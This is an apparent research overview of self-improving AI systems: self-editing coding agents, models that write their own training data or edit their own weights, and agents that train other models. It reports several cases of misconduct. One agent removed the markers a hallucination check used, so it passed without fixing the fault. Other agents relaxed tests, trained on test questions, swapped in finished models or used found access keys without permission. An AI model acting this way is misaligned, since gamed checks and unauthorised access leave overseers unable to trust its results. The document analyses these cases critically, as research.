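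The Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 both solved programming tasks and edited its own code, with no separate system to improve it. Each edit started from the best version so far. Under this rule, the agent abandons a new tool that lowers the score at first, even though the tool may raise it after further edits.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs of the original Gödel machine with tests, and it keeps old versions in case they prove useful. Zhang and colleagues began with one simple agent that had two tools, one to run commands and one to view or overwrite whole files. The underlying model stayed frozen throughout.

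Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive, which holds every agent so far that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is its benchmark score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. In an invented archive of three agents, the best scorer is not the likeliest parent:

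| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent. It is given the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the hidden tests for that task with their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like an ordinary software issue. Because this input includes the hidden tests, answers could in principle have leaked into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

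The parent then makes the proposed change to a copy of its own code, and the edited copy becomes the new agent. Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, every new agent gets 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it still works. If it does, it gets another 50. An agent that solves more than 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets 140 more, for a total of 200. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only 51.3% of new agents met this requirement, so self-modification often broke an agent's ability to edit code.

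### What 80 rounds achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller programming exercises in six languages, and its score on the full set of 225 tasks rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The edits were ones a competent engineer might have made. One agent replaced the command that overwrote a whole file with one that swaps a single passage, and only if the passage occurs exactly once. It also wrote tests for the new command. Many later agents descended from it. Other edits let agents view selected lines of a file, make several attempts at a task, and call a model again to pick the best attempt. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents and would probably have been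 abandoned under the rule of always editing the leader.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 tasks used to guide the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
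| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system hardly improved. The version in which the original agent does all the editing is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, because the agent making the edits never gets better. It still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many edits and keeping the good ones, and at most about a third came from the agents becoming better editors.

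### How much of the gain is luck

A score on a limited number of tasks has a margin of error. If an agent's true success rate is p and it attempts n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an agent that solves 50% of 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. It is 2.8 points for the starting agent, which solves 20%, and about 4.5 points for the difference between the two. The gain of 30 points is more than six times that, so it is almost certainly not due to chance, but a gain of 3 points easily could be. This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so the true error of the difference is probably somewhat smaller.

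The gap between the full system and the version with a fixed editor is less certain. On SWE-bench it is 11 points, a little over twice its standard error if both scores come from 200 tasks. On Polyglot it is 10 points, or only five tasks out of 50. The standard errors also leave out variation between runs of the search, each of which would produce different edits. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's result seems repeatable. Repeating the SWE-bench comparison properly would cost well over $100,000.

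Picking the best of many agents also biases results upward. Suppose that 40 agents all have a true success rate of 40%, so none of the edits made any difference. If each agent is tested on 60 tasks, the scores will have a standard error of 6.3 points, and the highest of the 40 will on average be about 54%. An experimenter who reports that score will seem to have found an improvement of 14 points. With 200 tasks each, the false gain shrinks to about 7 points.

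The Polyglot results probably contain some of this bias. The winning agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been unusually easy.

Fu and colleagues found a more extreme case on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The highest scorer in their search solved 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 14 for the starting agent. When they ran both agents three times on the full set of 89 tasks, the highest scorer averaged 28.1% and the starting agent 29.2%, so the apparent gain was not real. A simple remedy is to test the chosen agent again on tasks that played no part in the choice, though this takes considerable computing time.

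Selection alone can't account for the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the starting scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. This rules out a lucky run with the original model, but the evolved scaffold may still suit those tasks in particular, since the same 200 were used. In a stricter test, they moved the agent evolved on SWE-bench to Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%.

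### A better scaffold or a newer model

The same transfer tests make it possible to compare the value of a better scaffold with the value of a better model.

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
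| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered more. The newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the starting scaffold, presumably because overwriting whole files is a clumsy way for any model to repair a large project. In the evolved scaffold, the newer model scored 9.5 points higher than the older one.

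On Polyglot, by contrast, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score to 32.0%, slightly above the score o3-mini had reached after 80 rounds of self-modification. Switching to the evolved scaffold added only 1.3 points for one Claude model and 1.2 for the other, less than the standard error of about 3 points. Much of what the system learned on Polyglot probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share, although Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models.

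Zhang and colleagues concede that better models may make some scaffold engineering unnecessary on current benchmarks, but they expect tools, external memory and parallel attempts to remain useful on harder tasks. Much newer models have since scored far above 50% on SWE-bench Verified. A self-modifying scaffold can improve a frozen model's results, but only within the limits of what the model can do.

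### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from 2025, changed how the search picks a parent. An agent that scores well may not produce good descendants, for example because its code is hard to extend or because it is poor at diagnosing itself. The new rule pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants, as *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

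Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants 12 of 30, while agent B has solved 5 of 10 and its descendants 21 of 30. A itself has the better score, but its family has solved 18 of 40 tasks (45%) and B's has solved 26 of 40 (65%), so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to edit B. For each agent, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that fit the family's results, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide when there is little evidence, so a new agent still has a chance of being chosen. The system also decides at each step whether to create another agent or run one more test on an existing one, so it devotes fewer resources to agents that look unpromising.

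Fu and colleagues compare several systems on the full Polyglot benchmark, all using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The starting agent scored 20.0%, the Self-Improving Coding Agent 25.1%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 30.5%. The 3.4-point gap between the last two is within the margin of error. There is stronger evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine needs less computing. It used 347 processor hours, while figures from Fu and colleagues imply over 2,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also point out that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests different agents on different random tasks, so some agents look good only because they drew easy ones.

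### Learning from more than one failure

In both of these systems, each edit responds to a single failed task, and it may be hard to tell from one failure whether the scaffold has a general fault or the task was just unusual. The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but it can also show the editor how the same agent behaved on two different tasks, or how two agents from different branches handled the same task. These comparisons use records already in the archive, so they require no extra tests.

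Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why seeing more than one failure should help an editor fix the scaffold. Suppose a task requires four parts of the scaffold to work, and one of them is faulty. An editor that sees only this failure has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the faulty part. If it then repairs that part with a probability of 0.8, its chance of a successful fix is 0.2. Suppose the agent also failed a second task, which shares only one required part with the first. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in the shared part, and the chance of a fix rises to 0.8.

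Two failures can have different causes, and comparing them then directs the editor to a part that works. Liu and colleagues prove that comparison helps if the comparative evidence is sound. Experiments are needed to test whether real logs provide such evidence.

Their main result is by far the highest of any system here. Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%. Liu and colleagues note that 93.3% is higher than the score of GPT-5, a much larger model. But GPT-5's score comes from a public leaderboard, not from a run with the evolved scaffold, so it does not show that the small model is the better programmer. The rise from 50.8% also does not show by itself how much the comparisons contributed, since editing from single failures would have raised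 the score too.

### What it costs to check an edit

Writing an edit is cheap, and finding out whether it works is expensive. Fu and colleagues measured both for one new agent on Polyglot:

| Step | Cost | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the edit | $0.12 | 0.19 |
| Ten comparisons by an AI judge | $0.44 | 0.04 |
| Testing on 50 tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 |

Testing an edit costs 50 times as much as making it. On SWE-bench, which uses larger projects, Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 to test one agent on 60 tasks. The cost of testing is therefore the main limit on how many edits a system can try. It also tempts researchers to test on fewer tasks, which makes it more likely that an edit will score well by chance.

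Their system, SIFT, therefore puts an inexpensive opinion ahead of the expensive test. A judge model receives the complete source code of two agents and picks the one it expects to do better, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results. Each new agent faces up to ten strong rivals in this way. SIFT then gives every agent a strength θ, chosen so that the formula

chance that the judge prefers i to j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

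fits all the verdicts so far as well as possible. An agent with strength 3 should win three comparisons in four against an agent with strength 1. The resulting ranking, along with any test scores, determines which agents SIFT edits next and which it tests first. It doesn't have to wait for the tests of one agent before it starts editing another.

With o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT raised the full Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1%, and three more runs finished between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% with the same model. Fu and colleagues report the cost of their run as $150 in one place and about $87 in another, both small sums for this kind of experiment. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, SIFT reached 31.1% for about $34. It beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine by 0.6 points, which is one or two tasks out of 225, so the only meaningful difference is SIFT's lower cost.

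The judge was most useful on Terminal-Bench. The agent it ranked first had solved 18 of 50 tasks in the search, one fewer than the false winner, but averaged 36.7% in the three full tests. The judge had also found real faults in the false winner's code. The new checking step ran only if someone turned on a setting that was off by default, a fault that a test score can't reveal. The new command tool was described as remembering earlier commands, but it started afresh each time.

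However, the judge in the best runs was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the ones doing the coding, so some of the improvement came from outside the system, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Without a judge, the o3-mini search reached 29.8%. The judge's ranking was also imperfect. Across 50 agents in one run, its correlation with the agents' real scores was 0.68, and this fell to 0.40 when the judge saw only the code changes instead of the full files.

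### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing an agent. These instructions were specific to programming, and no agent could change them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes edits into one program, and let the system rewrite both. The editing part's initial instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

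The researchers ran each version of the system five times. On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. In another test, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. The median accuracy of the best agents on held-out papers rose from 0% to 71%. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, and a coin toss would have been right half the time, so 50% is a fairer starting point. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0% on this task. A version with diagnosis instructions that people had rewritten for the task reached 59%, but the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. Hyperagents may therefore do no better than a system adapted by hand, though they don't require an engineer to adapt them.

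Some of the edits did concern the improvement process. One hyperagent wrote a tool that recorded every version's score and calculated whether scores were rising or falling. Another edit added a lasting memory. In one entry, the system recorded that its latest version accepted 94% of papers and that accuracy had dropped to 52%. It attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous edit and planned stricter criteria for the next one.

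The most important experiment tested whether the editing part had become better at editing. Zhang and colleagues took editing parts developed on paper review and a robotics task and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each editing part, gave it 50 rounds, and measured how much the best resulting grader improved on the initial one.

| What they transferred | Median gain in accuracy |
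|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The evolved task-solving part | 10 points |
| The evolved editing part | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The first and third rows come very close to a proper test for an improver gain. The evolved editing part did much better than the original in all five runs.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because it was measured against weak baselines. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, while random guessing among the four possible grades would be right 25% of the time. The original editing part usually made no progress in 50 rounds, presumably because it never fixed the format. When Zhang and colleagues instead let the systems keep rewriting their editing parts for 200 rounds, those that began with transferred hyperagents reached 64% and those that began from scratch reached 61%, which is not a significant difference. The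 earlier experience gave the systems a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the level they eventually reached. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### What people kept fixed

None of these systems could change everything about itself.

| System | What it could rewrite | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Model, benchmark, diagnosis step, selection rule |
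| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, benchmark, selection by descendants |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, benchmark, selection rule, the kinds of comparison |
| SIFT | The agent's code, except protected files | Model, benchmark, judge, selection rule |
| Hyperagents | The task-solving and editing parts | Model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds, selection rule |

Zhang and colleagues have also tried letting hyperagents change the selection rule, but only in a preliminary experiment. Researchers had practical reasons to keep the model and the selection rule fixed. Training a new model in every round would be extremely expensive, and searching over selection rules would multiply the number of runs. The fixed benchmark has the more basic purpose of letting researchers compare one version with another. A system that could edit its own tests might get a perfect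 score by deleting the hard ones.

### When an agent defeats the check

Even a fixed test may not be safe if it relies on something the agent can edit. In a separate trial of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were using. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a made-up command and result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this, and ran the system for 150 rounds.

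One agent scored 1.67 using honest methods, which included removing invented results from the output. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two edits, but it had not fixed the fault. Against its instructions, it had removed the markers that the check used to recognise invented results, so the check found nothing wrong.

It is unclear from the agent's code whether the model meant to deceive anyone. A comment next to the edit describes it as a change to a more structured format, a common kind of tidying in programming. A search that rewards high scores favours an edit that keeps the check from detecting problems, whether or not the edit was meant to do that. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. They caught this case because the archive preserved every edit and they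 went back and reviewed the changes.

Fu and colleagues saw something similar in SIFT, where the model that diagnosed agents occasionally proposed relaxing the tests, for example by allowing more time or more retries. In response, they limited which files an agent could write to and rejected any edit to the testing code. These precautions are sensible, but they would not have stopped the agent with the perfect score, because it removed the markers from its own code, which it was supposed to edit.

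## Experiments on AI systems that change weights or train models

The agents in these experiments rewrote their scaffolds but left the weights frozen, so the underlying model limited how much they could improve. Other researchers have let a model change its own weights, either by producing material for further training or by overwriting them directly. Still others have given agents a different model to train, which is closer to how companies produce successor models.

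### Writing its own training data

A language model can use a document in its prompt, but it does not retain the information once the conversation ends. To make the facts last, someone has to train the model on them, and the document is often poor training material. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes a test with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The model correctly answered about 33% of the questions on passages it could not see, and training it directly on the passages barely raised the score.

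In June 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), in which a model rewrites a passage into notes for its own training. Given a paragraph about a historic city, it might write separate notes on the city's location, age and cultural role. Ordinary software trains the model on these notes and tests the updated version on questions about the passage. In an outer loop, the model writes several sets of notes, and the software trains it to write more like the ones that led to better scores.

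The outer loop bears on recursive self-improvement because it trains the model to produce better training data. The SEAL paper reports about 40% accuracy with notes the model wrote before this training and 47% with notes it wrote afterwards. This is close to a small gain in the model's ability to improve itself. The later notes also worked slightly better than notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. On a second test, a small selection of visual puzzles, the success rate was 72.5%, according to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025).

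People chose SEAL's passages and puzzles, as well as the questions that determined its reward. When the researchers applied one update after another, SEAL's performance on earlier tasks fell considerably, according to El Español. Because of this forgetting, it can't improve for very long this way.

### Overwriting weights directly

Weights are numbers in a file, so a program can also change them without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to a copy of its own weights and blocked every form of training. They asked the model for an edit that would reduce its most common failure on mathematics problems without lowering its accuracy.

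In that failure, the model did not finish its answer. About a third of the answers reached the 16,384-token limit. In one case, the model repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered.

A session begins with a report of the model's results on practice problems. The model then takes one action at a time. It can run Python code that reads or changes the weights, answer practice problems with and without its current edit, or read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. It may run itself up to 20 times. The edits affect only a copy of the model, so a bad edit can't impair the model making it.

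In an early session, the model compared its hidden states in 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. It took the difference between the two averages as a direction, written as a vector u of length 1, and changed two matrices in layer 8 by the rule

new W = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This shrinks the part of the layer's output that points along u by 5%. For example, if u is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (2.85, 4). Accuracy on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The gain just passed the significance test that Fan and colleagues had fixed in advance.

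They then ran eight sessions with an extra safeguard. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the model had no access to. In five sessions the model withdrew, three times because none of its edits had helped in its own tests and twice after seeing the result of the extra check. It submitted the other three:

| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Held-out accuracy |
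|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Raised a value that affects how fast a layer's memory fades, by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Reversed and amplified one direction in the last layer | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the same memory value by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be chance, while the gain in session 1 could easily be.

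Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and most of its code failed to run. The models with 4 and 9 billion weights added random noise to parts of their weights. The 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits after they left it unable to solve any test problem, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. That may be right, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, and the largest model's first session produced nothing either.

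A failed session on an ordinary fault is hard to interpret, because there may be no edit that would fix it. Fan and colleagues therefore also deliberately damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by filling eight rows of one matrix with very strong noise. The copy then solved nothing. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, compared the largest value in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model capped extreme values, which raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the model's changes to 19 healthy matrices lowered the score. Weaker noise did not break the model, so the damage had to be unusually easy to spot.

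### Whether the gains accumulate

Fan and colleagues write in their summary that the model's accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. In press coverage of the result, Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports eight consecutive rounds of improvement, but The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) says the gains do not accumulate.

The second account is correct. According to the paper's appendix, every session starts from the original weights, so session 8 produced the whole 6.6-point gain without building on session 2. Accuracy rose only because each submitted edit replaced the one before, and the three happened to arrive in ascending order of accuracy. The sessions differed only in their random numbers, so three edits of different quality would arrive in that order one time in six by chance. If sessions 1 and 8 had swapped places,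 the model in use would have ended at 57.8%.

The extra check could not have identified the best edit either. It showed the same gain for sessions 1 and 8 and ranked session 2 highest. This may be partly because each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the final test.

The same group soon ran an experiment in which gains could have accumulated. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, had a 27-billion-weight model carry out household tasks in a text simulation. Between stretches of work it had four sessions, which they call nights, each starting from the weights the last one had left. The model kept an edit on the second night, which raised the share of tasks it completed from 41.6% to 45.2%. It kept nothing on the third and fourth nights. Fan and colleagues describe the loop as recursive by construction, but no improvement has yet built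 on an earlier one, and four nights are too few to show that this can't happen.

### Ability added or ability released

An edit that raises a score may give a model a new ability or let it use one it already had. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B make it possible to tell which happened, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Dividing the share of correct answers by the share of finished ones gives the accuracy among finished answers:

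| Version | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| After session 2 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| After session 8 | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The edited versions finished more answers and got the same share of those right, so the edits seem to have let the model use ability it already had. This still helps users, because an unfinished answer is useless to them. The household edit worked similarly, by reducing the number of replies that hit a 512-token limit before naming an action.

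A more dramatic result from early November 2026 has a similar explanation. In a blog post, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large commercial model, edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open one. Astra used Python to examine the small model's weights and its answers to practice problems, then changed 131,072 of its weights (0.016%). The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

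After the edit, the share of the small model's answers that ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33.1%, according to iXBT's «Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей» (2026), a Russian news report. Its score on an instruction-following test also rose from 21% to 62.3%, as one would expect if the edit had fixed a general tendency to repeat itself. The MIT group also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeats itself, and found no significant gain in mathematics. Ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that a small edit could remove.

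Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), working at the Alan Turing Institute, checked other parts of the MIT work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They did not rerun this edit, but they cite an outside audit. The audit found that the gain came from stopping the loops and shrank sharply under other sampling settings, which control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. A user might therefore have gotten some of the benefit by changing those settings.

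Writing weights can give an ability to a network that starts with none. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights in one reply, without running any code. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with the 517 that the MIT group had reported. Only 815 of the weights in the MIT group's network were nonzero. Two models, working separately, translated one of Astra's networks back into short Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

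Such a network resembles hand-written code more than a trained network does, because Astra worked out a strategy and then expressed it in weights. The method works much less well on tasks where nobody can write the strategy down. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape gets 96.7%.

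Editing a language model is harder still. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a set of 42 tasks on reading and changing weights. Leading agents could write working control policies (networks that choose a system's actions) but could not yet repair language models. The MIT result may therefore depend on a fault that was unusually easy to fix. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an agent may find a helpful edit by search, without understanding the network. Search is good enough for raising a score, but anyone deciding whether to use the edited model also needs to know what else the edit changed.

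### Why self-training needs an outside signal

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes many attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model can learn from its own output if something can check its answers and pick out the better ones.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 300 are right. A checker that passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones lets through 270 right and 140 wrong, so 66% of the new training data is right. If the checker passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share stays at 30%, and the model learns nothing about which of its answers are better.

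A model that judges its own work can easily approve wrong answers, since the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer may also make it look right. This probably happened in the experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, where the judge passed more and more answers while the share of correct ones stayed at 20%. SEAL and the weight-editing sessions avoided this problem by scoring the model against answers from outside the model.

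Training a model on unfiltered AI output can make it worse. Suppose a name occurs in 1 of every 1,000 texts, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the name is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the name is missing, the successor can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on the successor's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this loss of rare material in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Keeping the original human texts in every training set prevents the name from disappearing.

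Outside signals can come from an answer key, a program that either runs or crashes, a measurement of the world, or a person. They are plentiful and easy to get in mathematics and programming, which is probably why most of these experiments use one or the other.

### Agents that train another model

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, use tools and answer questions well. Companies assign teams of specialists to this stage, called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent can do the work alone. Each agent received a small base model (one that has had no post-training), a benchmark to improve its performance on, a single graphics processor and 10 hours. The agent could search the internet and choose its own data and methods, but it could not train on the test questions, alter the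 test or submit a different model. The experiment covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to make the base model Gemma-3-4B better at writing Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tried. The agent found a public set of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove copies of the test questions. It then started training on about 203,000 examples, but this was far too many, and training timed out after more than five hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the trained model scored 28.7%. The agent trained again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The model calls cost $4.62.

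The best agent overall, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models and 51.1% for the official versions post-trained by the models' developers. The base models scored 18.1% when their prompt included a few worked examples, which is a fairer starting point than 7.5% because much of their trouble was with the format of the answers.

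| Target | Base models shown examples | Best agent | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Python functions | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
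| Weighted average | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The agent's overall lead is 5.1 points under the benchmark's weighting. The task of calling software tools alone contributes about 5.5 points, so across the other six tasks combined, ten hours of training did no better than putting a few examples in the prompt.

Some agents did beat the official models on narrow targets. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calls, where Google's version scores 67%, and another trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its developer's version. These results show that an agent can optimise hard for one clear score, but not that the agents were better engineers, because the official models have to do many other things. Rank and colleagues also count a 33% to 31% result on graduate-level science as a win, but such a small gap could easily be due to chance.

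Some agents cheated by training on test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An AI judge checked runs for forbidden data or swapped models, and any run it flagged got only the base model's score.

The scores rose quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to 17.1% for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 23.2% for Opus 4.6. Developers have since released much stronger models, so 23.2% probably understates what agents can do now.

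### Shortcuts in the data

An agent that trains models can also raise a score through the data, with no tampering at all. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three prediction tasks that each contain a shortcut of this sort. In one, the target is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

where x holds the features, such as a customer's age and region, β says how much each one counts, and bₑ is a quirk of the individual customer e that the features don't reveal. Suppose the features predict that someone will spend 10, but this customer always spends about 7 more. An honest model predicts 10 and is off by 7. A model that looks up the customer's earlier purchases predicts 17 and is almost exactly right. The public test contains the same customers as the training data, so the lookup scores very well. A hidden test contains only new customers, and there it fails.

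Prasad and colleagues told seven agents to raise the public score, and AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are far higher than those Thaman found with other tasks, partly because the shortcut was the easiest route to a high score. In a third task, where the labels were assigned by coin flip and there was nothing to learn, the rate was 16.3%.

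It is debatable whether all of this counts as cheating. In half of the runs, the instructions didn't mention that the result had to work on new customers, and a shop that wanted predictions for its existing customers would be right to use their past purchases. The other half are better evidence, because the instructions warned against these exact shortcuts. The shortcut rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. The warning lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut more often with it. Six of the seven agents usually showed in their records that they had recognised the problem.

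Reward hacking can also become less common as an agent improves. In an experiment called AIDE², a research agent rewrote its own scaffold for eight days and kept seven changes. Huxiu reports that its rate of reward hacking on a group of held-out tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. The lower rate would still be a serious problem in an agent that trains successors with little supervision.

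### Speeding up real and practice training

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had sped up one routine in the training code of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs each version and builds on the ones that score best. Gemini models therefore helped speed up the training of their successors. Engineers chose the routine and supplied the measure of speed.

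The two percentages imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. To keep reducing training time, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up many other parts of the process.

In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made a small model's training code about 52 times faster. Anthropic had fixed the goal and the correctness checks in advance. The difference between this result and the 1% for Gemini is probably due more to the starting points than to the AI systems. Google's experts had already worked hard on Gemini's code, while the code in Anthropic's test evidently left a lot of room for improvement. The result doesn't mean that Claude could make the training of a full-sized model 52 times faster.

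### Research with and without a clear score

Anthropic has also given agents an open research problem, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This question concerns people too, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The measure was how much of a gap the supervision recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%.

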